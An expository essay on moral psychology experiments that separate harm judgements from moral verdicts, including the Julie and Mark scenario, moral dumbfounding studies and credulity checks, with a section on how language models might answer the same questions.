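# Telling moral verdicts apart from beliefs about harm, in people and in language models

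## A judgement of harm and a judgement of wrong: the first experiments

Moral psychology studies how people come to judge acts right or wrong. One of its long-running questions is whether people condemn an act because they believe it hurt someone. Most everyday wrongs, such as theft and violence, have obvious victims, so psychologists turned to acts that many people condemn but that appear to hurt nobody. They asked separately whether each act was wrong and whether it harmed anyone. Researchers now ask language models, the computer programs behind chat assistants, the same two questions.

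The best-known of these acts comes from a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling in France during a summer break from college. One night, alone in a cabin near a beach, they decide that it would be interesting and fun to have sex. Julie already takes birth control pills, and Mark also uses a condom. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and they keep the night a secret, which makes them feel closer. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) reprint the full story in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* and describe it as a fixture in debates about the role of reason and passion in morality.

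A reader can ask whether what the siblings did that night was wrong, and whether it hurt anyone. The answer to the first question is a verdict, a stated judgement that an act is wrong, acceptable or deserving of punishment. The answer to the second is a harm answer. It may differ from the respondent's harm belief, which is what they think about whether the act hurt, or was likely to hurt, someone. For example, a student may tell an interviewer that nobody was hurt but still think the siblings will regret it for years.

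Two yes-or-no questions give four possible pairs of answers.

| Harm answer | Verdict | An act that many people would place here |
|---|---|---|
| Someone was hurt | Wrong | A girl pushes a boy off a swing because she wants it |
| Someone was hurt | Not wrong | A dentist drills a tooth |
| No one was hurt | Not wrong | A girl goes for a walk dressed entirely in blue |
| No one was hurt | Wrong | Julie and Mark make love |

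If verdicts follow from harm, people should condemn the girl at the swing and have no complaint about the girl in blue. Nearly every rival theory leads to the same predictions, so those answers do little to distinguish between the theories. The dentist's case is also consistent with a harm-based theory, because its defenders mean unjustified harm, and the patient has agreed to the drilling for the sake of the tooth. Only the answer "no one was hurt, and it was wrong" conflicts with the theory, because the respondent condemns the act while denying the harm that the verdict is supposed to be based on.

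A two-part test measures the judgement of harm and the judgement of wrong for the same act and compares them. A dissociation is a result in which the two judgements disagree. It is easier to establish than dependence, the stronger claim that the judgement of wrong would change if the judgement of harm changed. Agreement between the two does not establish dependence, because someone who answers "hurt" and "wrong" may have condemned the act first and identified a victim afterwards.

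### Why psychologists began to ask about harm separately

Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg began an influential line of developmental psychology that built harm into the definition of morality, limiting it to acts that affect other people's welfare. Elliot Turiel developed this view into a theory of how children classify social events. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) describes the theory before testing it. In this theory, a child sees that hitting hurts a classmate and concludes that it is wrong everywhere, even if adults allow it. Children also think it is wrong for a boy to wear jeans to a school with a uniform, but because this hurts nobody, they think it is wrong only at schools with such a rule. Acts that mainly affect the person who performs them belong to neither group, and according to the theory, other people should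 not regulate them.

Psychologists call theories of this family rationalist, because they treat the verdict as a conclusion. A person perceives an injury, an injustice or a violated right, brings it under a principle, and arrives at "wrong". In the literature on harmless acts, the principle that matters most is the harm principle, on which breaking a moral norm is wrong only if someone is harmed. (Turiel's own account has more in it than that, since it covers rights and justice as well as welfare.)

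Richard Shweder, a cultural psychologist, thought that this was true of the West but not of the whole world. In 1987 he and two colleagues compared Americans with Brahmins and members of low castes in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar. All the Indian groups treated rules about food, dress and the roles of the sexes as obligations binding on everyone, while Americans treated some of the same rules as local custom. Shweder concluded that the moral domain extends beyond harm in many cultures.

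Turiel and two co-authors replied with an objection that has shaped the method since. One of Shweder's stories concerned a widow who eats fish. Americans see the ban on this as arbitrary, but people in Bhubaneswar believe that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, that a widow who eats it will act on her urges, and that she will offend her dead husband's spirit. An Indian respondent who condemns the widow therefore has in mind a victim the American hasn't considered. The two may hold the same moral principle and disagree only about the facts. Nobody had asked respondents what harm they saw, and without that information a difference in verdicts can't show whose morality extends beyond harm.

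Haidt, Koller and Dias designed their study to meet that objection. On his publications page, Haidt describes it as the published version of his dissertation and says it examines the debate between Turiel and Shweder.

### Flags, chickens and a question about victims

Haidt and colleagues interviewed 360 people in three cities: Recife, in the poor northeast of Brazil; Porto Alegre, in the richer south; and Philadelphia. In each city they formed four groups of 30, dividing people by age (children of 10 to 12 and adults of 19 to 26) and by social class. The richer adults were university students. The team recruited the poorer adults outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia, from a night-school class in Recife, and from among the maids, gardeners and other manual workers in the participating students' homes in Porto Alegre.

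The stories had to feel wrong while leaving no one worse off. Each is a harmless-taboo case, a short story about a widely condemned act, written so that nobody is hurt:

- A woman finds an old national flag in her closet, cuts it up and cleans her bathroom with the rags.
- A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, and then does not go because he is very busy.
- A car kills a family's dog in front of their house. They have heard that dog meat is delicious, so they cook the body and eat it.
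- A brother and sister like to kiss each other passionately on the mouth, and they find a secret hiding place to do it.
- A man buys a dead chicken once a week, has sexual intercourse with it, then cooks it and eats it. (Only the adults heard this one.)

All the acts are private. Turiel had pointed out that burning a flag in public may distress onlookers, which would give even a strict believer in harm-based morality grounds to object. The team also included comparison stories from earlier work in Turiel's tradition: the girl who pushes a boy off a swing, a boy who ignores the school uniform, and a man who eats with his hands. The Philadelphia Board of Education refused to let interviewers read the kissing story to public school children, which suggests that the taboo stories did offend people. The team had to replace that story with one about a boy who makes himself vomit so that he can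 eat more candy.

After each story the interviewer asked six questions in a fixed order. Was the act very wrong, a little wrong or perfectly OK? Why? Did it hurt anyone, and if so, who and how? Would it bother you to see someone do it? Should the person be stopped or punished in any way? If people in one country did this often and people in another never did, would both customs be OK, or would one be bad? A respondent who called one custom bad was treating the act as universally wrong, which Turiel and many philosophers take as the mark of a moral judgement rather than a judgement of custom.

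The harm question is the innovation, and it came after respondents who disapproved of the act had said so and tried to explain why. This gave them a reason to name a victim. If the order biased the answers at all, it probably made "harmless but wrong" answers less likely, so the number of such answers is unlikely to be an artefact of the order.

Adults mentioned a victim or possible victim in 38% of the cases. Most of these were the actors themselves. For example, the son might feel guilty, or the man with the chicken might fall ill. Only 13% of cases produced a victim other than the actor. The exception was the kissing story, the one most like Julie and Mark, because incest was the hardest taboo to write as harmless. In that story, 36% of adults thought the siblings might suffer, through guilt or disturbed sexual development, and another 23% named someone else, mostly the parents if they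 found out. Across the five stories together, the amount of harm adults saw did not differ by city or class to a statistically significant degree.

The groups differed a great deal in their verdicts. For each adult group, the table gives the average percentage of the five taboo stories that drew each response. The "harmless only" columns include only cases in which the respondent said outright that no one was hurt and that the act would bother them.

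| Adult group | Someone hurt | Wrong | Stop or punish | Stop or punish, harmless only | Universally wrong | Universally wrong, harmless only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 40 | 91 | 63 | 65 | 70 | 76 |
| Recife, students | 41 | 63 | 35 | 47 | 26 | 33 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 51 | 78 | 57 | 60 | 64 | 79 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 35 | 59 | 34 | 41 | 29 | 28 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 34 | 85 | 63 | 78 | 63 | 60 |
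| Philadelphia, students | 28 | 40 | 19 | 16 | 14 | 10 |

If verdicts followed from perceived harm, the "harmless only" figures should fall towards zero. They come close among the Philadelphia students, but in the poorer groups they stay the same or rise. Adults in West Philadelphia wanted the actor stopped or punished in 78% of the cases they themselves had called harmless, compared with 16% for students at the nearby University of Pennsylvania. The groups also differed on individual stories. Half of the West Philadelphia adults would have stopped or punished the woman who cut up the flag, but none of the 30 students would. For the man with the chicken, the figures were 80% and 27%.

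Turiel's objection about the widow cannot explain the difference in verdicts. The groups saw roughly the same amount of harm, and the difference remained in cases where the respondent named no victim. Weaker feelings don't explain the students' permissiveness either. Philadelphians of both classes reported being bothered more than Brazilians did, yet the Philadelphia students were the most permissive adults in the study.

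Children treated the taboo acts as universally wrong in 69% of cases, compared with 39% for adults on the same stories, although the children identified no more victims and had first been given a warm-up meant to get them used to the idea that customs may differ. The most common response was fully permissive in only four of the 12 groups, the three groups of students and the richer Philadelphia children. Class mattered more than country. Students in Philadelphia had more in common with students in Brazil than with their own poorer neighbours, which is a problem for psychology because so many of its subjects are students.

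Besides income, the groups differed in religion, schooling and, in two of the cities, race, and the team recruited them in different ways, so the study does not show which of these differences made people moralise. Haidt and colleagues acknowledge this, but their main claim, that harm-based morality is not universal, requires only that some groups condemn acts they call harmless.

The evidence is weaker than it looks for another often-repeated claim by Haidt and colleagues, that feelings predict verdicts better than beliefs about harm do in the groups that mostly condemned the acts. They calculated how often a respondent's answer about universal wrongness matched their answer about harm, and how often it matched their answer about being bothered. In the seven condemning groups, being bothered matched better (70% against 56%), while in the four permissive groups harm matched better (66% against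 55%). But people in the condemning groups said yes to most questions about bother and to most about universal wrongness, so the two answers would often have matched even if they were unrelated. A rough calculation from the published averages puts chance agreement in these groups at about 59% for bother and 45% for harm, so each exceeds chance by about 11 points. In the permissive groups, the two are also about equal after accounting for chance. This problem affects the claim that feeling is the better predictor, but not the dissociation in the table, which does not rest on this comparison.

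### The dumbfounding interview

The interviewers also recorded people's reasons. Some respondents did little more than restate the rule ("because it's wrong to eat your dog"). Such restatements made up 21% of justifications among poorer adults in Recife and 4% among Philadelphia students. Others had firm convictions but struggled to support them. One child who disapproved of cutting up the flag hesitantly suggested that it might clog the drain. McHugh (2018), in the doctoral thesis *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, treats these answers as the earliest evidence of what came to be called moral dumbfounding, which means holding on to a verdict, stubbornly and with puzzlement, without having reasons that support it.

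Haidt looked for it directly, with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy. Their study circulated as a manuscript from the University of Virginia, and Lund University lists it as a 29-page departmental report, *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). It never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. According to McHugh, its final sample was 30 people.

Those participants worked through five tasks, which the lecture slides *Moral Dumbfounding* describe with long quotations from the manuscript. Two were harmless-taboo cases: the story of Julie and Mark, and one about a woman working in a medical school's pathology lab who cooks and eats a piece of flesh from a body donated for research. A third was the story of Heinz, often used in Kohlberg's research, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife. The researchers used it as the comparison because it was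 the only task they expected to encourage analytical reasoning.

The remaining two tasks had no moral content, though they were meant to provoke an equally quick reaction. In one, the experimenter offered the participant a glass of juice before and after dipping a sterilised cockroach into it. In the other, he offered the participant two dollars to sign a paper selling him their soul after death and then rip it up. The paper had a note at the bottom stating that it was not a binding contract.

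Each task followed the same steps.

1. The interviewer asked whether the act in the story was wrong or, for the juice and the soul, whether the participant would do it.
2. The interviewer recorded the answer and any argument that came with it.
3. The interviewer then argued against the participant, in the role of a devil's advocate. With Julie and Mark and the cannibal, the main reply to anyone who condemned the act was that it had done no harm, and that an act is not wrong merely because it is disgusting.
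4. The participant filled in a questionnaire, rating how confused and irritated they felt, how confident they were in their judgement, and how far it came from reasoning or from a gut feeling.

The details of the Julie and Mark story serve the third step. The 1993 stories mentioned no harm, but respondents were free to imagine some. Here the pills, the condom, the secret and the closeness amount to stipulated harmlessness, a statement within the story that no harm occurred, and the interviewer can use each detail to rebut a claim of harm. The interviewer answered worries about birth defects by pointing to the contraception, and worries about the siblings' relationship by pointing out that the night had brought them closer. In a later interview that Royzman and colleagues quote, Haidt compares people in this position to someone who reaches deep into their pockets for another reason and comes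 up empty-handed.

The researchers looked for several signs of that state. Participants made what the manuscript calls unsupported declarations, such as "It's just wrong to do that!", dropped arguments they had begun, and became confused. Often they told the interviewer that they thought the act was wrong but could not find the words to explain why. Unsupported declarations were rarest with Heinz and significantly more common with Julie and Mark. Admissions of having no explanation followed the same pattern, and were also significantly more common with the cannibal and the soul contract.

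The comparison with Heinz is the best part of the study's design, though people who cite the study tend to forget it, as the lecture slides stress. An interviewer who contradicts everything a person says will fluster most people, whatever the topic. But the interviewer argued just as doggedly over Heinz, so the extra floundering over the other stories must have come from the stories themselves. People also ran out of reasons when discussing the soul contract, which involved nothing immoral, so the inability to explain a strong reaction does not seem to be peculiar to morality.

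At the start of the Julie and Mark interview, 20% of participants said that what the siblings did was OK. By the end, after the rebuttals, 32% did. Royzman and colleagues subtract 32% from 100% to get the 68% that writers often cite as the rate of dumbfounding.

The 68% is the share of participants who still did not approve at the end, including any who calmly kept their view for what they considered a good reason. Dumbfounding, by definition, also requires that a person be puzzled and lack a reason. McHugh points out that the manuscript reports no count of dumbfounded participants and gives no rule for identifying them. The 68% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share who were dumbfounded. The sample had only 30 people, so the rise in approval from 20% to 32% amounts to about four of them.

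In a later chapter, Haidt and Björklund briefly mention a second study, in which half of the participants did an attention-demanding task during the interview. They say the task increased dumbfounding without changing anyone's verdict or making participants easier to persuade. If so, this would suggest that finding reasons and reaching a verdict draw on separate mental resources. The manuscript does not report this study.

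### From the interview to a theory

Haidt based his 2001 social intuitionist model, a general account of moral judgement, on these findings. According to the model, a person who hears about Julie and Mark feels a flash of revulsion and knows at once that the act is wrong. Reasoning normally starts later, when somebody asks for a justification, and serves mainly to influence other people. Rationalists, by contrast, hold that people reach the verdict by reasoning.

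The argument from the interview to that conclusion has several steps, and it helps to have them written out.

1. Most participants condemned what Julie and Mark did.
2. They accepted that it had hurt no one.
3. Harm was the only thing that could have given them a reason to condemn it.
4. A person whose verdict rests on a reason will abandon the verdict, or at least waver, when the reason is gone.
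5. Most participants did not abandon it.
6. So their verdicts did not rest on reasons. They came from intuition.

The interview supports the claims that most people condemned the act and that most of them continued to condemn it. The other claims are assumptions, some of them substantial. The most disputed is that participants accepted the siblings' act as harmless; Royzman and colleagues argue that most people never believe this. The assumption that only harm could supply a reason is also open to doubt. A person may think sex between siblings is wrong in itself, as many people think lying is, and an interviewer who keeps repeating that no harm was done does not address that reason. The researchers had some grounds for this assumption, since people in Western cultures commonly justify their moral condemnations by pointing to harm. In the 1993 study, though, it was mainly the students who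 did so.

According to McHugh, Haidt holds that if reasons grounded moral verdicts, people would be able to state them. The philosopher Andrew Sneddon, among others, has replied that a person can have a reason without being able to articulate it. That seems right, since most English speakers follow rules of grammar that they could not state if asked. But a reason that nobody can state or rebut is very hard to tell apart from an intuition.

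Someone who accepts every step but the last may still question the appeal to "intuition". A verdict that survives the loss of its stated reasons might come from revulsion, or equally from a rule absorbed in childhood and never examined, which would also leave the person unable to explain it. Haidt and colleagues had been more cautious in 1993. They proposed that feelings be added to harm as a source of moral judgement, and that the link between harm and judgement runs in both directions, because people sometimes condemn an act first and then conclude that it was harmful. The students' verdicts and harm answers agreed fairly well, but Haidt and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain which had produced the other.

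Together, the two studies establish something narrower than the theory but still considerable. Many people will call an act wrong, and want it punished, directly after saying that it hurt no one, and some of them cannot say why. This shows a dissociation between people's verdicts and their answers about harm. Whether it also shows a dissociation between their verdicts and their beliefs about harm depends on whether they meant those answers, and the researchers who ran the 1993 and 2000 interviews assumed that they did.

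### A language model as the respondent

A language model can answer both questions about Julie and Mark in a second or two, but the way it produces its answers is some reason to be careful about treating them like another student's.

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every fragment of text that might come next. Its developers start with random numbers inside the function and adjust them, using an enormous body of mostly human writing, until the function predicts well. To generate a reply, the system picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. Small changes in a prompt can change the probabilities, and therefore the reply. The wording and order of the two questions therefore matter at least as much as they did in Recife.

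A model trained only to predict text can continue a question in many ways, some of them useless. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good replies and on ratings that people or other models give its own replies. This post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant and shapes what it declines to discuss and what it condemns. If a model declines to discuss the story of Julie and Mark, it has not given a moral verdict, so a researcher who counts refusals as condemnations will overstate how harshly the model judges.

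The model usually picks each fragment of text at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce "wrong" one time and "not wrong" the next. Researchers therefore submit the prompt many times and report how often each answer appears. A figure of 80% then describes one model's tendency to give an answer, rather than the share of people who hold an opinion.

Human writing is full of condemnations of incest, in scripture, law, fiction and gossip, and few of them mention whether a particular couple used contraception. A language model can become good at predicting this material by linking the topic directly to the verdict, without estimating harm. It will also have learned, from other material, how people answer when asked whether anybody in a story got hurt, and those answers depend heavily on details such as contraception and secrecy. The model's two answers can therefore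 draw on separate patterns in the text, and predicting text well doesn't require them to agree. The patterns may even come from different people, since the Philadelphia students and their neighbours across the city gave quite different pairs of answers to the same stories, and a body of text large enough to train a model contains writers of both kinds. Post-training can widen the gap if the raters reward disapproval of taboo sexual acts and ignore what the model outputs about victims.

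A model could therefore produce "harmless but wrong" without anything like the flash of revulsion that Haidt attributed to his participants. It could also produce "harmful and wrong" because people who condemn incest often then mention damaged families. The two answers would then agree even though the harm assessment had played no part in the verdict.

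## Checking whether people accept that the act is harmless

In the dumbfounding interview of 2000, the interviewer kept reminding participants that Julie and Mark had come to no harm. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone asked whether participants believed this. When Tamler Sommers later interviewed Haidt about the experiment, Haidt also answered the usual objections by pointing to what "we say in the story".

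That answer assumes that participants believe the act is harmless because the story says it is. The writer decides what happens in the cabin, but readers have their own beliefs about what happens to brothers and sisters who sleep together. A reader may understand every sentence and still expect that one of the siblings will regret the night, or that a parent will find out. A reader who expects this has an ordinary reason to condemn the act, and their verdict agrees with their belief about harm, whatever they tell an interviewer.

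The story also doesn't cover the rest of the siblings' lives. It ends with them feeling closer, so someone who expects trouble later isn't contradicting it.

Royzman and colleagues collect evidence that people find it hard to set aside what they know, even when asked to. Readers have trouble with a sentence about cats eating carrots even when the story has introduced a world of vegetarian cats. In a 1980 experiment by Anderson, Lepper and Ross, participants read invented cases suggesting that people who take risks make good firefighters, or bad ones. After being told that this evidence was worthless, they still judged almost as if it were sound. If a retraction has so little effect, a line about a special secret is unlikely to overturn what a student believes about incest.

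Royzman and colleagues asked participants whether they could believe the story's claim that no harm occurred. They used this question, called a credulity check, in three studies and separated it from the verdict in a different way in each.

### Belief without a verdict

In Study 1, 24 undergraduates in a social psychology course read the story during a class break. The researchers removed the question about whether the act was OK, so the students had no stated verdict to defend. The students rated how believable they found four claims, from 0 (not believable at all) to 100.

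| Claim | Mean rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Julie and Mark will keep the night a secret | 83 | 72 to 94 |
| They will never have sex again | 37 | 26 to 48 |
| It will not harm their relationship or how they feel about each other | 24.75 | 12 to 38 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 | 9 to 31 |

Most of the students believed the part of the story about the secret. Their doubts were about the claims that make the act harmless. Every student rated at least one of the four claims at 40 or lower, and 16 of the 24 rated at least one at 10 or lower.

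Finally, the researchers asked the students what effect the night would have on the siblings' lives in the real world. They scored a negative effect as −1, no effect as 0 and a positive effect as +1, then multiplied the score by the student's confidence on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was −68.33. They asked this question last because they expected negative answers that might influence the others.

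The low rating of 20 is hard to interpret without a comparison story. "No bad consequences" for anyone close to the couple is a sweeping claim, and many readers would doubt it even about two unrelated friends who slept together on holiday. If the students had also rated such a story, the difference between the ratings would have shown how much of their disbelief was about incest. Study 1 shows that these readers did not accept the act as harmless, which is enough to undermine the assumption behind the 2000 interview, but it doesn't show that they considered the act unusually harmful.

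### How an interview changes what people say

Haidt could reply that participants begin by doubting that the act is harmless, and that the interviewer's job is to remove those doubts. His participants did stop mentioning harm once the interviewer had answered their objections. Royzman and colleagues designed Study 2 to test whether people who stop mentioning harm have also stopped believing that the act could cause it.

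The researchers interviewed 28 undergraduates individually, using a version of the story with an extra assurance that the siblings had no regrets. Twenty-one said that what the siblings did was not OK. Each of the 21 then chose any number of reasons from a printed list and could add their own. Two of the listed reasons were that the act *will* harm the siblings emotionally or harm those close to them, two were that it *could have* done so, and a fifth was the dangers of inbreeding. The sixth option was for students who had no strong reason but just felt that the act was wrong, and the researchers counted choosing it as a declaration of dumbfounding.

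The interviewer then recited a fixed speech about consent, contraception, privacy and the absence of regret, and ended by telling the student that "it's a given that no harm has occurred or will occur." The interviewer asked again for the verdict and then for reasons, this time reminding the student to bear in mind that there was no harm. The student answered the credulity check, on the last page of the booklet, only after this.

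Two of the 21 students had declared themselves dumbfounded before the speech. The other 19 heard it, and none changed their verdict. The average number of reasons chosen from the list fell from 2.04 to 0.28. Altogether, 15 students declared themselves dumbfounded. The replication succeeded by the signs that interviewers in the 2000 study had looked for.

In the credulity check, all 21 students who disapproved said they could not believe that the night would have no bad consequences, and 19 of them also could not believe that it would leave the relationship undamaged. They had crossed out their reasons on the previous page, but they still held the belief behind those reasons.

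Royzman and colleagues think that an interviewer who plays devil's advocate gets people to stop talking about harm without convincing them that the act is harmless. Similarly, physics students told to ignore air resistance will leave it out of their answers, even though they know that air slows a falling ball. After the interviewer has said twice that no harm occurred, a polite participant takes this as a rule of the exercise, and someone who keeps talking about harm risks seeming slow or uncooperative. People also tend to defer to whoever is running a study.

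The reasons that students abandoned are evidence for this explanation. "It could have harmed them" is an objection about risk, so learning that no harm occurred does not refute it. Yet the average number of these reasons fell from 0.95 to 0.14. Ten students had also written their own reasons, which all amounted to incest breaking a moral norm. The speech did not address norms, but seven of the ten later said they had no strong reason.

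At the end, the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to the 17 students who had abandoned their harm-based reasons while still believing the act was harmful. All of them agreed they had been wrong to drop those reasons. Six could not say why they had done it. Most of the rest said they had felt pressure to, or thought they were supposed to answer as if nobody was harmed.

These explanations deserve some caution because the students gave them to an interviewer who had just shown that they had contradicted themselves, and they may again have agreed out of politeness. The answers to the credulity check are better evidence, because a student who said "I am not able to believe" that no harm would follow had to disagree with what the interviewer had been arguing for several minutes.

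The most quotable result, that all 21 students who disapproved of the siblings' act disbelieved the claim of no bad consequences, is weak because five of the seven who approved disbelieved it too. Evidently people can have a general suspicion that something bad will come of an act and still call it OK. Only two students believed the claim, and if those two were picked at random from the 28, both would be approvers about one time in 18. The question about the relationship separates the groups much better. Of the 21 who disapproved, 19 expected damage to the relationship, compared with one of the seven who approved.

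Supporters of the original study can also appeal to its comparison between stories. Butterfill, in the lecture handout *Moral Psychology*, is unconvinced by the critique because Haidt's method compares different kinds of event. According to the manuscript counts in the lecture slides *moral dumbfounding what it is*, participants told the interviewer 38 times that they could not find the words to explain themselves when discussing Julie and Mark, compared with 24 times for the cannibal, 22 for the soul contract and only 2 for Heinz and the drug for his dying wife. The interviewer pressed them just as hard about Heinz as about the others.

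But the pressure was different. With Heinz, the interviewer disputed people's reasons without ruling any out, so a participant could keep talking about the wife's life or the chemist's property. With the siblings and the cannibal, the interviewer said that the most obvious reason did not apply, and the note on the soul contract did the same. The comparison therefore controls for the strain of arguing with someone, but not for the effect of learning that one's best reason doesn't count. A drunk driver who gets home safely would make a better control, because nearly everyone has a good reason to condemn him and an interviewer could still keep insisting that he hurt nobody. If people also struggled to defend their judgment of the drunk driver, such struggling would be poor evidence that a person has no reasons.

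### Counting the people with no reason left

A dumbfounded person, by definition, has no reasons for the verdict, so an accurate count must exclude anyone who has a reason. Royzman and colleagues tried to do this in Study 3, with 53 undergraduates who completed three surveys over about six weeks.

In the first survey, the students read the story and said whether it was OK for the siblings to make love. About 68% said it was not. In the second survey, four weeks later, they chose whether breaking an established moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone is harmed (the harm principle) or is inherently wrong, whether or not anyone is harmed. They then reread the story and answered the credulity check. A third survey, two weeks later, measured disgust, political views and the wish to appear good or consistent.

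Students who accept that the act was harmless and hold the harm principle have no reason, by their own standards, to condemn Julie and Mark. Only these students could qualify as dumbfounded. Between the second and third surveys, the researchers interviewed those who had condemned the act anyway.

| Step | Students left | Share of all 53 | Share of the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the surveys | 53 | 100% | |
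| Accepted both claims of harmlessness and the harm principle | 14 | 26.4% | 100% |
| Had also said that the act was not OK | 4 | 7.5% | 28.6% |
| Had meant this as their own disapproval | 3 | 5.7% | 21.4% |
| Kept the disapproval without resolving the conflict | 1 | 1.9% | 7.1% |

The count fell from 53 to 14 mostly because students did not believe the act was harmless. Only about 17 accepted that it would have no bad consequences, so at most three of them can have been dropped for rejecting the harm principle.

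The interviewer showed each of the four remaining students a summary of their answers and asked them to review it with the relevance of harm in mind. If they changed nothing, the interviewer pointed out the conflict. One woman withdrew her verdict and another gave up the harm principle. One man explained that by "not OK" he had meant only that society disapproves, and that he personally did not. The other man admitted the conflict, confirmed that he disapproved, and changed nothing. That is one person in 53, compared with the 68% usually cited from the original study.

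The rate of dumbfounding about Julie and Mark in Study 3 depends on the denominator. It is one in 53 among all the students, but 39 of them could not have qualified as dumbfounded. The other 14 are the relevant group for estimating how often people condemn an act when they have no reason of their own to, and one of them kept condemning it to the end. A 95% confidence interval around one in 14 runs from below 1% to about 34%, so Study 3 is compatible with dumbfounding being very rare and with its affecting a third of the people who could show it.

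The interview also tends to lower the count of dumbfounded people. By their own standards, the two women had no support for their verdicts, yet they had held them, apparently for weeks, and gave them up only when someone asked them to check their answers for consistency. The definition requires stubbornness, so leaving them out is correct, but a researcher who wanted to know whether people condemn acts without a reason would count them. Later experiments that use other criteria find dumbfounding again.

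The surveys also provide the paper's strongest evidence that verdicts are related to beliefs about harm. Of the 14 students who accepted both the harm principle and that the act was harmless, 29% had condemned it, compared with about 82% of the other 39 (calculated by subtraction). Condemning the siblings correlated at 0.60 with expecting damage to their relationship, 0.295 with disgust, and −0.43 with being politically liberal.

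When the researchers entered six of these measures into one statistical model, only the relationship question and politics still predicted the verdict. In that model, the odds of condemning the act were 45 times higher for students who expected damage to the relationship. The size of that figure is unreliable because the sample is small, the two credulity questions overlap heavily, and adding one more measure raised the figure to 84. The direction of the association is more trustworthy.

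The comparison may also have been unfair to disgust, because the students reported it six weeks after giving their verdicts, rather than four as with the credulity check, and the scale covered only gagging, nausea and loss of appetite. The gap between surveys also doesn't show whether the verdict or the belief about harm came first. A student who condemned the siblings in the first survey could have inferred from that verdict that they would suffer, and still believed it when taking the second.

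All three samples, 105 people in total, came from psychology courses. This is a serious limitation because in the 1993 interviews, university students' verdicts followed perceived harm most closely. Royzman and colleagues accept that the results may change with other people and other stories. They add that dumbfounding should be even rarer in traditional communities, whose members can also appeal to authority, custom or natural law. They may be right about dumbfounding, but they are conceding that such people condemn acts for reasons other than harm, which was the main finding of the 1993 interviews.

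### Harm that was likely but did not happen

The credulity check identifies people who reject the story's assurances. But a person could accept all of them and still object on grounds of harm, because an act can risk harm without causing any. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) gives the example of a drunk driver who reaches home safely. People condemn him for the risk he took, and the fact that he hit nobody doesn't excuse him. Julie and Mark also didn't know beforehand how the night would turn out. On this account, the interviewer's reminder that they came to no harm is true but doesn't answer the objection that they took a risk.

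Risk might also explain the answers in the 1993 interviews, which disbelief in a stipulation cannot. Nobody told respondents that the acts were harmless; they said so themselves when the interviewer asked whether anyone was hurt. But "Did it hurt anyone?" is only about what happened, so a "no" doesn't rule out a belief that the act was risky.

Stanley and colleagues tested the idea in four online experiments with adults in the United States. They changed Julie and Mark to first cousins so that fewer people would give the harshest possible rating. They also used the 2000 interview's cannibal story, whose main character is called Jennifer. In the first experiment, 238 people rated how likely it was that each act could have had harmful consequences and then how wrong it was, both on scales from 1 to 7. The two ratings correlated at 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for Jennifer.

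The next two experiments, with 205 and 200 people, added four new stories and ratings of disgust and other emotions. Each new story states outright that nobody suffered any harm or ill effects.

| Story | Correlation of wrongness with perceived risk | Correlation of wrongness with disgust |
|---|---|---|
| Julie and Mark, cousins | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Jennifer and the donated body | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| A man and his grandmother kiss and rub against each other | 0.54 | 0.62 |
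| A hiker has intercourse with a dead coyote | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| A brother and sister touch each other's genitals | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| A brother and sister kiss with their tongues | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Stanley and colleagues found that people who felt more disgust also saw more risk, and concluded that earlier findings about disgust may really have been findings about risk. For most of these stories, the overlap better fits the opposite conclusion, that the findings about risk are really about disgust. In the story about the cousins, a rough calculation from the published correlations shows that the correlation between risk and wrongness drops to about 0.18 among people who report equal disgust, while the correlation between disgust and wrongness remains about 0.67 among people who see equal risk. The coyote story is the only one that clearly supports the risk explanation. However, many people say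 "disgusting" when they mean that they disapprove, so some of the link between disgust and wrongness may be the same opinion reported twice. Royzman's group used a scale of bodily symptoms, which is less open to this problem.

Correlations can't show whether risk affects the verdict, so the fourth experiment varied which possibilities people considered. Its 636 participants each read one story. Half then read about three ways the act could have caused harm but did not. For the cousins, the birth control could have failed, their relationship could have suffered, or friends and family could have found out. The other half read about three harmless ways the story could have been different, such as the trip being to Switzerland.

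The reminders of harm raised the average wrongness rating for the cousins from 4.57 to 5.04, and for Jennifer from 6.11 to 6.46. Both increases are statistically significant but small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants were assigned at random to read one list or the other, so the lists must have caused the differences.

It is less clear that a change in perceived risk explains the harsher verdicts. Participants rated only wrongness, so their ratings can't show whether the reminders made the acts seem riskier. Reading a list of unpleasant possibilities may have led people to answer more harshly without changing their view of the risk. Even if perceived risk does explain the change, people who had read only about harmless differences already rated the cousins' act above the middle of the wrongness scale and Jennifer's close to the top. The experiment supports the claim that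 many people's verdicts respond to thoughts of possible harm, but how much of the original condemnation comes from those thoughts is unknown.

The experiments also don't separate risk from actual harm, although the argument depends on the distinction. They included no question about whether harm had occurred. The same correlation would appear whether participants who gave a 6 for likely harm accepted the happy ending and thought the cousins were lucky, or disbelieved the ending, as most students in Royzman's first study did.

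Stanley and colleagues raise a further difficulty themselves. Driving sober to the supermarket also puts other people at some risk, and nobody condemns it, so a theory based on risk has to say how much risk is too much. They leave that question open. Until someone answers it, "they took a risk" can justify condemning almost anything. A critic could reasonably ask why people who object to the risk that remains with two forms of contraception don't object to the risk of skiing.

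### Reasons that have nothing to do with harm

*Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Stupefaction*, a 2012 chapter by the philosopher Daniel Jacobson, had criticized the dumbfounding argument more broadly. His critique bears on the assumption that only harm could have given participants a reason to condemn Julie and Mark. As Royzman and colleagues present the critique, someone could condemn the pair from nearly any standpoint in Western moral philosophy.

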